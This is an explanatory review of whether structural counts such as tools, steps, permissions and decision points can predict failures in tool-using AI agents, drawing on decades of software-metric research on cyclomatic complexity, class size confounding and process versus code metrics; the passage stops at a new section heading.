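# Can structural complexity metrics predict failures in tool-using AI agents?

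## What is counted, and what the counts should predict

A tool-using agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a search, a database query or a shell command. The code around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the prompt, the tools, any memory and the loop. *How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, describes a cycle in which the model receives the prompt and tool definitions, requests one or more tool calls, gets the results, and continues until it answers without requesting a tool call. A run is one attempt at one task, from first step to last.

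A developer can count an agent's tools, the steps its tasks take, the permissions it holds and the points where its behaviour can branch. These structural metrics describe how a system or task is built, not how well it performs. Software engineers have computed similar numbers for ordinary programs for about fifty years. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. They found that many of these metrics mostly reflected the program's length. As with programs, the hope is that easily computed counts will show where agents are likely to fail. Whether they can depends on what one counts and how one defines failure.

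### A refund assistant and its four counts

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that deals with lost parcels and has six tools. Four only read data (find_customer, read_order, track_parcel and search_policy), and two change it (change_address and issue_refund). A customer writes that a parcel never came. The model first calls find_customer and search_policy together, then read_order, then track_parcel, which shows no delivery. It then calls issue_refund and writes a reply.

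The refund assistant has six tools, but its developers could merge the four reading tools into one with a "mode" setting, and the assistant would do exactly what it did before with three. GitHub (2025), the code-hosting company, made this kind of change when it merged six tools for reading pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) into one with a "method" setting that takes six values. Carey, in *Code Mode*, describes a more extreme case from the internet company Cloudflare, where two tools, one to search and one to execute code, reach more than 2,500 operations. Tool count would wrongly rank an agent with those two tools as simpler than the refund assistant.

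Rombaut (2026) ran into the same problem when comparing the source code of 13 coding agents in *Inside the Scaffold*, and so reports two counts. The registration count is the number of tools as the model sees them, and it ranges from 0 to 37. In the agent with no tools, the user picks the files and the model writes its edits as text. The capability count groups tools by what they do: read, search, edit, execute, validate, or inspect the state of the repository. An agent with one shell tool and an agent with separate tools for commands, tests and style checks both cover "execute". Rombaut compares agents by capability, but the registration count is the better measure if long tool lists confuse models.

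The menu can also be far longer than the task requires. GitHub (2025) noted two months after its merger that a user who needed only two tools had to load groups containing 27. The other 25 are distractor tools, meaning tools that are offered to the agent but are of no use for the task, such as change_address in the refund run.

A step is one turn of the loop, in which the model acts and sees the result. The refund run has four steps but five tool calls, because the first step included two. Counting the closing reply as a step would make five steps. Anthropic's documentation uses both conventions on one page. Its example run takes four turns, the last of them text only, but the setting that caps turns counts only the three that use tools. OpenAI's *Running agents* uses "turn" for an entire run. Tools that execute code make counting harder still, because one call can chain several requests.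 In Carey's example, an agent investigating a website's defences against floods of traffic makes four tool calls, the last of which contains two requests.

The number of steps written in an agent's code can also differ from the number it takes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use, 16 of which relied on structured workflows. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always goes through coverage lookup, medical necessity review and risk identification, but works on its own within each stage. Counting those three stages doesn't tell us how many steps the agent takes. The paper's survey also found that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a human intervenes. That figure measures the number of steps between human checks, not the length of the whole task.

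Permissions are rights to read, change or send something outside the agent. The refund assistant has six if each tool carries one, or two if only rights to change data count. A right that needs approval is harder to count. Anthropic's software lets developers approve some tools in advance, block others, and require approval for the rest. If a person must confirm every refund over $100, the assistant has something like half a permission. Restricting permissions can also change the tool count. With one type of access token, GitHub (2026) hides the tools that the token does not cover, which lowers the count. With another type, it shows all the tools and refuses forbidden calls, so the count stays the same.

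The kind of permission an agent has probably matters more than the number of permissions, because a tool that can click anywhere on a screen still counts as one tool. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classifies 177,436 public tools by whether they are for perception, reasoning or action, and separately by whether they are narrow or general-purpose. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer.

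Stein drew these tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. The standard has labels for whether a tool is read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with the outside world. But the tool's developer supplies the labels, and a post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns that they cannot show how risky a tool is, because that depends on what else is in the session. The dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. The refund assistant meets all three conditions with its reading tools alone, since customers write to it and it writes back.

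That leaves decision points, the places where behaviour can branch. They occur in the code, in the prompt and in the model's own choices. Suppose the shop's code has one branch (large refunds go to a person) and its prompt has two conditional instructions. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds. In one component of MetaGPT, a framework for building agents, it reports 57 branches in the code and 26 instructions in the prompts, 7 of them conditional. Conventional software metrics miss those seven. Counting branches and conditional instructions still doesn't capture what the model may do at each step. An agent with six tools can make four successive calls in 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 different sequences, even ignoring what the model puts into each call.

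### Before the run and after it

The refund assistant has two sets of numbers, and they become available at different times.

| Count | Known before deployment | Known only from the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 6 offered | 5 used |
| Steps | Any cap or fixed sequence in the code | 4 taken |
| Permissions | 2 rights to change data | 1 exercised |
| Decision points | 1 in the code, 2 in the prompt | 5 choices by the model, including the choice to reply |

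Only the middle column can help someone decide whether to deploy. Numbers from the run can still help someone stop a run that is going wrong, which is a more modest but worthwhile use. They need careful interpretation, because a stuck agent may keep trying, and its high step count is then a symptom of the failure. A total taken after the last step cannot be used to predict that run's outcome, which is already known.

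Per-run counts can also be hard to get. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to join separate requests from its customers' agents into sessions. Anthropic can count the agents' tool calls, but not how many belong to one run.

### Failures, incidents and severity

A failure is a run that does not achieve its task. An incident is an event in which a deployed agent causes or nearly causes harm, whether or not it achieves its task. If the refund assistant cannot find the order and hands the customer to a person, that is a failure but not an incident, because nobody is worse off. If it pays the refund but quotes another customer's address in the reply, it has achieved its task but caused an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a real case in which an agent with remote access to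 a user's computer made unintended changes and left it unusable.

Sources differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential danger a "hazard". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near misses, while the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm. They also list as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a fault makes the refund assistant pay the wrong customer 400 times overnight, a study could record 1 incident or 400, and its correlations would change accordingly.

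Failure totals also need to be divided by exposure, meaning how much a system is used and so how many chances it has to fail. An agent that fails in 1% of 10,000 runs produces 100 failures, while a much worse agent that fails in 20% of 100 runs produces only 20. Pan and colleagues use the standard engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment.

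How often something goes wrong is separate from how bad it is. One of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed lets its agent write bug reports for engineers but not touch the live system, which limits the harm a wrong report can do without making the reports more accurate. Permissions therefore seem better suited to predicting severity than task failure, and a permission count that predicts task failure badly shouldn't be rejected for that reason. Severity is also hard to average, because a single bad irreversible call could outweigh a great many harmless errors, even if such calls are rare. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as estimated by its own model, Claude, from limited context.

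### Correlation, and what is left of it

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. At 1 they always rise together, at −1 one always falls as the other rises, and at 0 there is neither tendency. Software studies often correlate ranks instead of raw values (Spearman's correlation) so that one very large program does not dominate the result.

Suppose that agents with more tools fail more often. Perhaps long menus confuse the model. Or perhaps developers give more tools to agents with harder jobs, and the hard jobs cause the failures. Difficulty would then be a confounder: a third variable that moves with both the metric and the outcome and so produces a correlation between them. Partial correlation is the correlation left between two variables after statistically holding a third one fixed. Writing x for the metric, y for the outcome and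 z for the suspected confounder, it is

```
(r_xy - r_xz r_yz) / sqrt((1 - r_xz^2)(1 - r_yz^2))
```

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y, and so on. The product r_xz r_yz is the correlation one would expect between metric and outcome if the confounder were all that connected them. The top line subtracts it, and the bottom line puts the remainder back on a scale from −1 to 1.

A hypothetical metric correlates 0.40 with failures and 0.80 with program size, while size correlates 0.50 with failures. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.40 − (0.80 × 0.50) = 0, so the metric adds no linear information about failures beyond what size already provides. If the metric correlated only 0.30 with size, the numerator would be 0.25 and the partial correlation about 0.30, so most of its correlation with failures would remain after controlling for size.

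The method accounts only for what z measures. Lines of code are easy to count, but task difficulty is harder to measure, and a poor measure of it leaves some of the confounding in place. The method can also hide a real effect of extra tools if they cause failures by making a program longer, because it holds length fixed. That matters to a developer deciding whether to remove tools, but much less to someone who only wants a forecast and may as well count lines.

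Many outcomes are simply yes or no, and for these a common measure is AUROC, the chance that a predictor scores a random failed case above a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Say three failed runs took 9, 7 and 4 steps, and four successful ones took 3, 4, 5 and 6. That makes twelve pairs of one failure and one success. The failed run is longer in nine of them and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC of step count is 9.5 / 12, or about 0.79. (Comparing only runs of the same task by the same model gives the within-task AUROC, which keeps differences in difficulty between tasks out of the score.)

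A predictor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly in practice when the event is rare. If there is one incident per thousand runs, an alarm that catches 80% of incidents and goes off in 10% of harmless runs will raise about 100 false alarms per thousand runs and, on average, 0.8 true ones.

A count has to pass three tests before it deserves much trust as a predictor:

1. Does the metric correlate with the outcome?
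2. Does it add anything to size or difficulty?
3. Does it hold on systems it was not fitted to?

A metric that passes only the first may just be a more complicated measure of size. The third guards against chance results, which are a serious worry when researchers try many metrics at once. Xu and colleagues tested 52 metrics against three outcomes, making 156 comparisons. At the conventional 5% threshold, about eight of those would look significant even if no metric worked. They therefore accepted a metric only if it was significant for all three outcomes with code size held fixed, and then tested the strongest ones on 20 components from six repositories they had not used before. Their outcomes were signs of maintenance effort, such as repeated bug fixes, so a metric that passes in their study predicts how much work developers will have to do, and may or may not predict failed runs.

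## Do software complexity metrics say more than program size?

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, has the longest record of the metrics for ordinary programs. It measures a program's control flow graph, in which boxes stand for pieces of code and arrows show what can run next. *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the largest number of linearly independent circuits in that graph after adding an arrow from each exit back to the entry. Circuits are linearly independent if none of them is a combination of the others. In practice, people calculate it by counting the forks in the code and adding 1.

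The shop in the refund example might use this function to decide whether an order qualifies for an automatic refund:

```
def can_refund(order, parcel):
    if order.refunded:
        return False
    if parcel.delivered and not parcel.disputed:
        return False
    for item in order.items:
        if item.final_sale:
            return False
    return True
```

The function has three "if" statements, one loop and one "and", which makes five forks and a cyclomatic complexity of 6. The "and" counts because the program looks for a dispute only if the parcel has arrived. The graph gives the same answer. If all the return statements lead to a single exit, it has 14 arrows and 10 boxes, and arrows minus boxes plus 2 is 6. Some tools ignore "and" and would report 5. The function is nine lines long, but in theory the metric is separate from size. Length doesn't enter the calculation, so a 200-line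 function with no forks would score 1.

### Symbols, classes and the programmer's burden

Maurice Halstead's measures, also from the 1970s, count symbols rather than forks. A symbol is either an operator, such as a plus sign, or an operand, such as a variable. Halstead's "volume" is the total number of symbols multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct symbols. The line `total = price + tax` has five symbols, all different, so its volume is 5 × log2(5), or about 11.6. Nearly every extra line adds symbols, so volume almost inevitably grows with length. *The Correlation among Software Complexity Metrics with Case Study* (2014) reports that volume and cyclomatic complexity both correlated closely with lines of code in one small data set, and that neither correlated much with the number of errors. The result on errors is weak evidence because most of the modules had no errors.

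Chidamber and Kemerer designed their suite in the early 1990s for object-oriented programs. These programs consist of classes, each of which bundles some data with the functions (methods) that work on it. A class can also inherit methods from another class. The suite has six metrics:

- Weighted methods per class is the number of methods in the class, where each method can carry a weight such as its cyclomatic complexity.
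- Response for a class is the number of methods in the class plus the outside methods that they call directly.
- Coupling between objects is the number of other classes that the class uses or that use it.
- Lack of cohesion is the number of pairs of methods that share no data, minus the number of pairs that do, with a minimum of zero.
- Depth of inheritance tree is the length of the longest path from the class up to the root of its family.
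- Number of children is the number of classes that inherit from it.

The theory behind such metrics is that tangled structure makes code harder to write, test and maintain, which leads people to make mistakes. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) reviews the experiments on this, which had mixed results. In one series, programmers changed a program with three levels of inheritance faster than an equivalent program with none. Another team partly repeated the work and mostly found the reverse. That team concluded that the number of methods a programmer had to trace to make the change mattered, rather than the depth of inheritance. That number seems closer to a measure of code size than of structure.

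The theory is also about human readers. In an agent, structure might instead cause the model to make mistakes while it runs, so even a well-supported theory of programmers' mistakes would not automatically apply.

### The telecommunications study

By the late 1990s, several teams had reported that the Chidamber-Kemerer metrics predicted faults, but almost all had tested each metric alone. El Emam and colleagues objected that big classes tend to score high on every metric and to contain more faults. They illustrated the problem with invented data on 220 classes.

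| Invented classes | Faulty | Not faulty |
|---|---|---|
| All, high coupling | 91 | 19 |
| All, low coupling | 19 | 91 |
| Large only, high coupling | 90 | 9 |
| Large only, low coupling | 10 | 1 |
| Small only, high coupling | 1 | 10 |
| Small only, low coupling | 9 | 90 |

Coupling has no relation to faults here among classes of similar size. The odds of a fault are 10 to 1 in large classes and 1 to 10 in small ones, whatever the coupling. When classes of all sizes are pooled, however, coupling appears to predict faults well. The odds are then 91 to 19 with high coupling and 19 to 91 with low coupling, about a 23-fold difference.

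They then looked for the same pattern in a real system, a C++ framework for telecommunications software. They studied 174 classes written by 14 programmers. Using the developers' records of each change, they traced failures that users had reported in the field to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. These faults are a better outcome measure than faults found in testing, which depend partly on how hard people test.

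For each metric they fitted two logistic regressions, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The fuller one was

```
log(odds of a fault) = b0 + b1 × metric + b2 × lines of code
```

and the simpler one left out the last term. They report how much the odds change when the metric rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between classes. A multiplier of 1 means no relation.

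| Metric | Correlation with lines of code | Odds multiplier, size ignored | Odds multiplier, size held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Response for a class | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Coupling between objects | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

To put the 1.74 in perspective, 70 faulty classes against 104 sound ones are odds of 0.67, or a 40% chance of a fault. Multiplying by 1.74 brings the chance to about 54%. That would be worth knowing, except that it disappears when lines of code enter the model. None of the multipliers in the last column differs significantly from 1, while size remained significant in all five models and multiplied the odds by between 1.86 and 2.80. (Two more metrics, depth of inheritance and the average number of parameters per method, had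 no relation to faults even with size ignored. Another three were zero for nearly every class, so the researchers dropped them.)

Taking logarithms of the variables didn't change the conclusions, and neither did accounting for who wrote each class, which was possible for 159 of them. But weighted methods and length are hard to separate because their correlation is 0.88, and with only 174 classes the multiplier of 0.80 is a rough estimate that doesn't prove the true value is 1 or below. The coupling result seems to be stronger evidence that the metrics add little beyond size, because coupling overlaps with size much less and its multiplier still fell to 1.02.

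Lines of code predicted better than the other metrics, but still not very well. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, no model that included size scored above 0.071.

El Emam and colleagues also reanalysed counts that Cartwright and Shepperd had collected from the design models of a real-time telecommunications system with 32 C++ classes, and the design metrics did better there. With lines of code held fixed, the number of defects still rose with the number of attributes in a class, the number of times it read, wrote or deleted data, and the number of states and events in its design. The sample is small, and several of these counts are strongly correlated with each other, so the six results are not independent. But they do show that controlling for size doesn't always remove a metric's association with defects, and El Emam and colleagues said that their own study did not settle the question.

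### Is size really a confounder?

The study was published as a journal article in 2001. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, disputed its central assumption that class size is a confounder. A confounder has to come causally before the variable it confounds. For example, age can confound a link between grey hair and heart disease because it comes before both. Evanco argued that class size does not meet this condition because it cannot be measured any earlier than many of the design metrics. Evanco also argued that including both size and a design metric can make a model internally inconsistent.

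Lopes and Ossher (2015) explain the second complaint in *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs*. The regression estimates how faults change if coupling rises while the number of lines stays the same. In real code, connecting one class to another usually takes extra lines, such as declarations, so holding size fixed makes little sense. The criticism implies that a model should use either the metric or size, whichever predicts better, but not both.

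The dispute is easier to follow with the possible causal arrangements side by side:

```
Confounding:  size -> metric, and size -> faults
Mediation:    metric -> size -> faults
Moderation:   metric -> faults, with a strength that depends on size
```

If size is a confounder, a class that has a lot to do is large and therefore has both many connections and many faults, so removing connections would not reduce the faults. If size is a mediator, adding connections requires more code, and the extra code contains extra mistakes. Removing connections would then reduce faults, even though a regression that holds size fixed would show no effect. If size is a moderator, the effect of connections depends on the size of the class, so they might be harmless in a class of 50 lines and dangerous in one of 2,000.

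Regression alone cannot distinguish confounding from mediation, because in both cases the metric's coefficient shrinks when size is added to the model. This supports Evanco's argument about what the 1999 results mean for programming guidelines. A team deciding whether to limit coupling cannot conclude from those results that coupling is harmless.

The argument about timing is less convincing. The amount of work that a class must do exists before anyone can count its lines or connections, and lines of code may be the best available stand-in for it. Coupling can also vary at a given size, since two classes of 200 lines can have very different numbers of connections. The regression compares such classes, so it doesn't require anyone to add a connection without adding a line.

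Evanco's objection doesn't make a metric more useful for prediction, since someone who only wants a forecast can count lines of code instead. The only real advantage a design metric could have is being available before the code exists, but El Emam and colleagues suggest that an early estimate of size might do just as well.

### Later studies of class size

Zhou and colleagues (2014) ran a formal test for mediation on six open-source systems and found that size did account for much of the relationship between the metrics and faults. According to Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the size effect in software fault prediction models*, Gil and Lalouche (2017) concluded that size is the only valid metric, and that the more closely a metric follows size, the better it predicts bugs. This led Gil and Lalouche to advise against controlling for size, which would make sense if size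 is what predicts the bugs. In an announcement for a doctoral seminar, Lalouche (2017) notes that researchers have proposed hundreds of metrics and that most of them correlate with module size.

The largest of these studies, *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021), seems at first to disagree. It examined 23 Java systems with about 11,400 classes and 2.5 million lines of code. Tahir and colleagues criticised the earlier tests for low statistical power and, in Zhou's case, for assuming normally distributed estimates. They used bootstrapping, which redraws the sample at random many times (here 5,000) to see how much an estimate varies. They split each metric's total effect on defects into an indirect part that runs through size and a direct part that does not. They concluded that mediation by size is inconsistent. Coupling between objects was the only metric for which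 they found it in a majority of systems, 13 of the 23.

It would be easy to read this as good news for the other metrics, but the scoring rule makes that a mistake. Tahir and colleagues count a case as mediation only if the total, direct and indirect effects are all significant. If size explains a metric's effect so completely that nothing direct is left, the case goes down as "no mediation". Their figures for Mylyn, a task manager for programmers, show how this works:

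| Metric in Mylyn | Total effect on number of defects | Part through size | Direct part | Scored as mediation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | 0.0037 | 0.0043 | −0.0005 (not significant) | No |
| Coupling between objects | 0.0064 | 0.0050 | 0.0014 | Yes |
| Fan-out (classes that the class refers to) | 0.0157 | 0.0085 | 0.0072 | Yes |

For weighted methods, the entire effect runs through size, just as one would expect from the 1999 study. Coupling keeps about a fifth of its effect and fan-out nearly half. So a "yes" marks a metric that retains something of its own, and the 13 systems are 13 in which coupling still had a significant relation to the number of defects after size entered the model. For weighted methods per class there were only 2. (The true numbers may be somewhat higher, since a metric can also miss a "yes" because the indirect part is not significant.)

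On this reading, the 2021 results mostly support El Emam and colleagues on weighted methods but contradict them on coupling. Sample size may explain the difference on coupling. Five of the Java systems average more than 1,000 classes each, against 174 in the telecommunications study, which makes a small direct effect easier to detect. Coupling might also plausibly do better than the other metrics because it counts a class's links to other classes, while weighted methods adds up the class's own methods.

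The findings on moderation are harder to use. In 2018, Tahir and colleagues found that size changed the strength of the relationship for weighted methods and coupling in most of the 17 systems they studied. In 2021, with more systems and a different kind of regression, those two metrics showed moderation in only a few systems, while response for a class and fan-out showed it in the most, with 10 each. If the findings depend this much on the choice of model, they're probably not safe to rely on. The team recommends testing for the effect of size separately in each system.

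### How closely forks follow lines

The metrics above describe whole classes. For single functions, there is a separate debate about whether cyclomatic complexity measures anything more than line count. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) takes the strong view that it does not. In one mature library, there was about one decision for every four executable lines, and lines of code and cyclomatic complexity were nearly interchangeable, like temperatures in Fahrenheit and Centigrade, with an R² of 0.93. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, and in the simple case it is the square of the correlation. The 0.93 probably overstates the fit a little, because the analysis forced the line through zero, which usually raises R².

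Landman and colleagues collected 33 earlier studies, most of which also reported a close relationship between complexity and size. For individual functions, the R² values ranged from 0.51 to 0.96 on untransformed data. They then measured the relationship in a far larger sample of 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions, and found an R² of only 0.40 for Java and 0.44 for C. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2017) lowered the C figure to 0.43 in a *Corrigendum*. Counting "and" and "or" as forks made almost no difference.

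Many earlier studies found a stronger correlation between size and complexity partly because they added up the numbers for many functions. A file with fifty functions has more lines and more branches than a file with five, whatever the individual functions look like. When Landman and colleagues summed both numbers over all the functions in each file, R² rose to 0.73 for Java and 0.70 for C. In a more extreme case, a 1984 study found no correlation across individual modules, then sorted them into five groups by size, averaged each group, and reported an R² of 0.94 from the five averages.

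This also matters for the telecommunications study, which calculated weighted methods per class by adding up the cyclomatic complexities of a class's methods. Such a sum would be expected to rise with lines of code, and the correlation was 0.88. Class totals also tend to correlate with each other. *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.79 between those two metrics across 862,517 Java classes. The poor performance of weighted methods per class therefore doesn't settle whether cyclomatic complexity is useful for a single function.

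The low R² values for single functions also need careful interpretation. Half of the Java methods have three lines or fewer, which leaves little room for branches, and a few enormous functions strongly influence the result. Leaving out the longest 0.1% raises R² to 0.59 for Java and 0.67 for C, close to some older findings. About half of the giant functions that Landman and colleagues inspected by hand were generated by other programs. But length also predicts complexity less well among ordinary long functions. A 100-line Java method can have a cyclomatic complexity anywhere from 1 to about 40, which seems to reflect a real difference between a long list of simple instructions and code with many branches.

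Landman and colleagues conclude that cyclomatic complexity is not redundant with program length. This is a fair conclusion about the two counts, but it doesn't yet justify using the metric to predict faults, because their data contain no faults. A column of random numbers would not be redundant with program length either. Justifying that use would take a different kind of study, one that tests whether the part of the metric that size doesn't explain is correlated with faults.

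### What remains once size is known

Researchers who have looked at that leftover part have usually found little. Wilson (2011), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*, a review with the same title as the 2001 article, quotes Herraiz and Hassan, who studied open-source C code and concluded that complexity metrics gave no more information than lines of code about the effort of understanding a file. For single Java methods, *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) reports that controlling for length usually also controls for other quality metrics, and advises developers to keep methods within 24 lines. The 2019 study of the mature library found no support for the usual beliefs about metrics and defects, but patterns are hard to find in a library from which users have been removing bugs for years.

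The coupling results in 13 Java systems and the counts of states, events and data accesses in the 32 classes suggest that some metrics measure more than size. These results deserve weight partly because the metrics count how a piece of code depends on other things or how many conditions it can be in, rather than how much text it contains. Overall, metrics that add up what is inside a class mostly reflect its size, while coupling sometimes adds a modest amount of information. None of these studies has shown that cyclomatic complexity adds much for single functions, even though there is room for it to do so.

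Dividing a metric by the number of lines, as many researchers do to remove the effect of size, works only if the metric grows in proportion to length. Lopes and Ossher studied more than 30,000 Java projects and found that many properties of code grew either faster or more slowly than the project. If connections grow faster than lines, for example, larger projects will have more connections per line, so the metric will still partly measure size.

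Comparing complexity metrics with size is harder for an agent than for a class. A class can be measured in lines of code, but an agent has code, a prompt, a list of tools and a task, any of which can be long, so it is less obvious how to measure its size.

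## How well defects were forecast in practice, and from what

Most of the studies above fitted a model to faults that developers had already found. A team deciding which files to inspect before a release needs a forecast instead, and a model that makes one is called a defect predictor. To build one, researchers take an old release and record measurements of every file, along with whether developers later fixed a fault in it. They fit a model, often a logistic regression, that turns the measurements into a probability that the file is faulty. Then they apply the model unchanged to a later release or another project and check whether the files with the highest probabilities were the faulty ones.

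The measurements can be code metrics, which describe the program as it stands, such as its length and cyclomatic complexity. They can also be process metrics, which describe how people have worked on the program, such as how often they changed a file and how many people changed it.

### Counting the cost of inspection

Two common scores are precision, the share of flagged files that are faulty, and recall, the share of faulty files that the predictor flags. Both depend on the probability threshold for flagging a file. AUROC needs no threshold because it uses only the ranking of files by probability. None of the three scores accounts for the extra effort of inspecting a file of 5,000 lines rather than one of 50.

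*How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better* (Rahman and Devanbu, 2013) therefore also scored predictors by the faults found per line inspected. If inspectors work down the ranking until they have read, say, 20% of the code, the score is the area under the curve of the share of faults found against the share of lines read, up to that point. At that cutoff, a random order scores about 0.02, and no order can score more than 0.2.

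The choice of score can reverse the result. Suppose a program has six files and the only available metric is length.

| Invented file | Lines | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2 |
| B | 600 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 2 |
| D | 100 | 1 |
| E | 100 | 0 |
| F | 100 | 0 |

Ranking the largest files first gives an AUROC of 0.75, while ranking the smallest first gives 0.25, which is much worse than guessing. But smallest-first finds more faults if the inspectors have time for only 400 of the 2,000 lines. They would read C, D, E and F and find three of the six faults. Starting with the largest files, they would get less than halfway through A and should expect to find less than one fault if the faults are spread evenly through the file.

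Scoring by lines ignores the effort of opening and understanding each new file, so it probably overrates rankings that put many tiny files first.

### Change history in a telephone switch

*Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 2000) compared code and process metrics on part of a telephone switching system. That part had 1.5 million lines in 80 modules, and a few hundred developers had changed it about 130,000 times. The main models used only information available at the end of March 1994 to predict how many faults each module would have over the next two years. There were more than 1,500 fault reports, but 18 modules had none and four had over a hundred each.

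The team used a baseline model with no theory behind it, which assumes that each module will have the same share of the faults in the next two years as it had in the last two.

| Model | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Same share of faults as in the previous two years | 757.4 |
| Number of past changes and average age of the code | 697.4 |
| The same, plus lines of code | 696.3 |
| Every past change, weighted by size and recency | 631.0 |

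Adding lines of code as a predictor reduced the error by only 1.1. The team simulated 2,000 data sets in which length had no effect, and 86% of them showed a larger reduction by chance. Complexity metrics did no better. Nearly all of them correlated almost perfectly with lines of code, and modules that were unusually complex for their length had no more faults than others with a similar number of changes. Landman's data lacked this kind of test, though the test may slightly understate the value of complexity metrics, because the team mostly used module totals, which tend to rise with length.

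The best model adds up a contribution from every past change to a module:

```
fault potential = sum of exp(-0.75 × years since the change) × log(lines changed)
```

A change made a year ago counts about half as much as one made today. Only this model clearly beat the yardstick, since the difference between 757.4 and 697.4 could have been due to chance. But it is uncertain how quickly old changes lose their influence. When Graves and colleagues repeated the analysis on one year in the middle of the period, the best value for the decay rate was 12 instead of 0.75, which would make a change almost irrelevant after three months.

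### Scattered changes and unclear ownership

A count of changes doesn't distinguish a quiet month from a chaotic one. Hassan (2009), in *Predicting Faults Using the Complexity of Code Changes*, suggested that developers introduce more faults when changes are spread over many files, because nobody can keep track of them all. Hassan measured the spread with entropy, a quantity from information theory:

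```
H = -(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + ... + pn log2 pn)
```

Each p is one file's share of the changes in a period. If four files receive 1, 1, 3 and 5 of ten changes, H is about 1.69. It would be 2 if the changes were spread evenly and 0 if they all went to one file. A file's score is the total entropy of the periods in which it changed. The most successful version gives older periods less weight.

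Hassan used an entropy metric computed from the second and third years of six open-source systems, including the operating system FreeBSD and the database Postgres, to forecast faults in the fourth and fifth. The error was 18% to 42% lower than with a count of past changes and 1% to 38% lower than with a count of past faults. The improvement over past faults was statistically significant in four of the six systems. Unlike the counts, the entropy metric gave less weight to older events. Without that weighting, it fitted the faults less well in all six systems, so part of the gain probably comes from emphasising recent work and not from entropy itself.

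Other studies looked at who makes the changes, including *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011), which examined code ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7. Ownership is strong when one developer contributed most of a component, rather than many people each contributing a little. Both the number of developers with little expertise in a component and the top owner's share of the contributions were related to faults before release and failures after it. An earlier report from the same group, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (2010), found similar relationships in the programming tool Eclipse and the browser Firefox, but their strength varied between projects.

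The evidence on ownership is mixed. In the telephone switch, the number of developers who had worked on a module did not help to predict its faults, and a later replication of the Windows study, using open-source software, raised doubts about whether its finding holds generally. The timing of changes may be more informative. *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* (Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues, 2010) predicted defects in Windows Vista components from repeated changes within a short time. Precision and recall were both well above 90%, better than with complexity metrics or organisational structure, but the study covered only one product.

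### Why code metrics kept flagging the same files

Rahman and Devanbu compared 54 code metrics with 14 process metrics on 85 releases of 12 open-source Java projects. They fitted each model to one release and tested it on the next. Code metrics reached an AUROC of around 0.8, and process metrics did significantly better. Adding code length, or even all 54 code metrics, to the process metrics did not improve the predictions. When the models were scored by faults found per line, code metrics did little better than a random order.

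The reason seems to be that code metrics hardly change. Their typical rank correlation from one release to the next was about 0.96, so the models flagged nearly the same files in each release. Many of those files had faults again, which is why the AUROC was respectable. But they were also large and had relatively few faults per line, so inspecting them was slow. The models were much worse at finding files that had recently become faulty. If a developer replaces a safe function for copying text with an unsafe one, the file's length and complexity stay the same, but its change history records the edit.

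The results for the process metrics are consistent with this explanation. Five of these metrics, including the experience of a file's owner, were also very stable from release to release, and models built on those five had an AUROC of barely 0.8. Models built on the more variable process metrics scored above 0.9.

*Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (2022) repeated the comparison on hundreds of projects and found an even larger gap. The median AUROC was 0.95 for the best models built on process metrics and 0.54 for the best built on code metrics, and median recall was 98% against 44%. It also reports that findings about which individual metrics matter most change dramatically between small and large studies. The advantage of process metrics is not always this large. When Madeyski and Jureczko (2015) added one process metric, the number of modified lines, to models built on code metrics,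 the improvement was significant but small.

The way these studies label files may also make change history look like a slightly better predictor than it is. A file usually counts as faulty only if someone fixes a fault in it, so a neglected file with undiscovered faults counts as clean. Files that developers frequently work on tend to get more scrutiny, so their faults are more likely to be found.

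### Taking a predictor to another project

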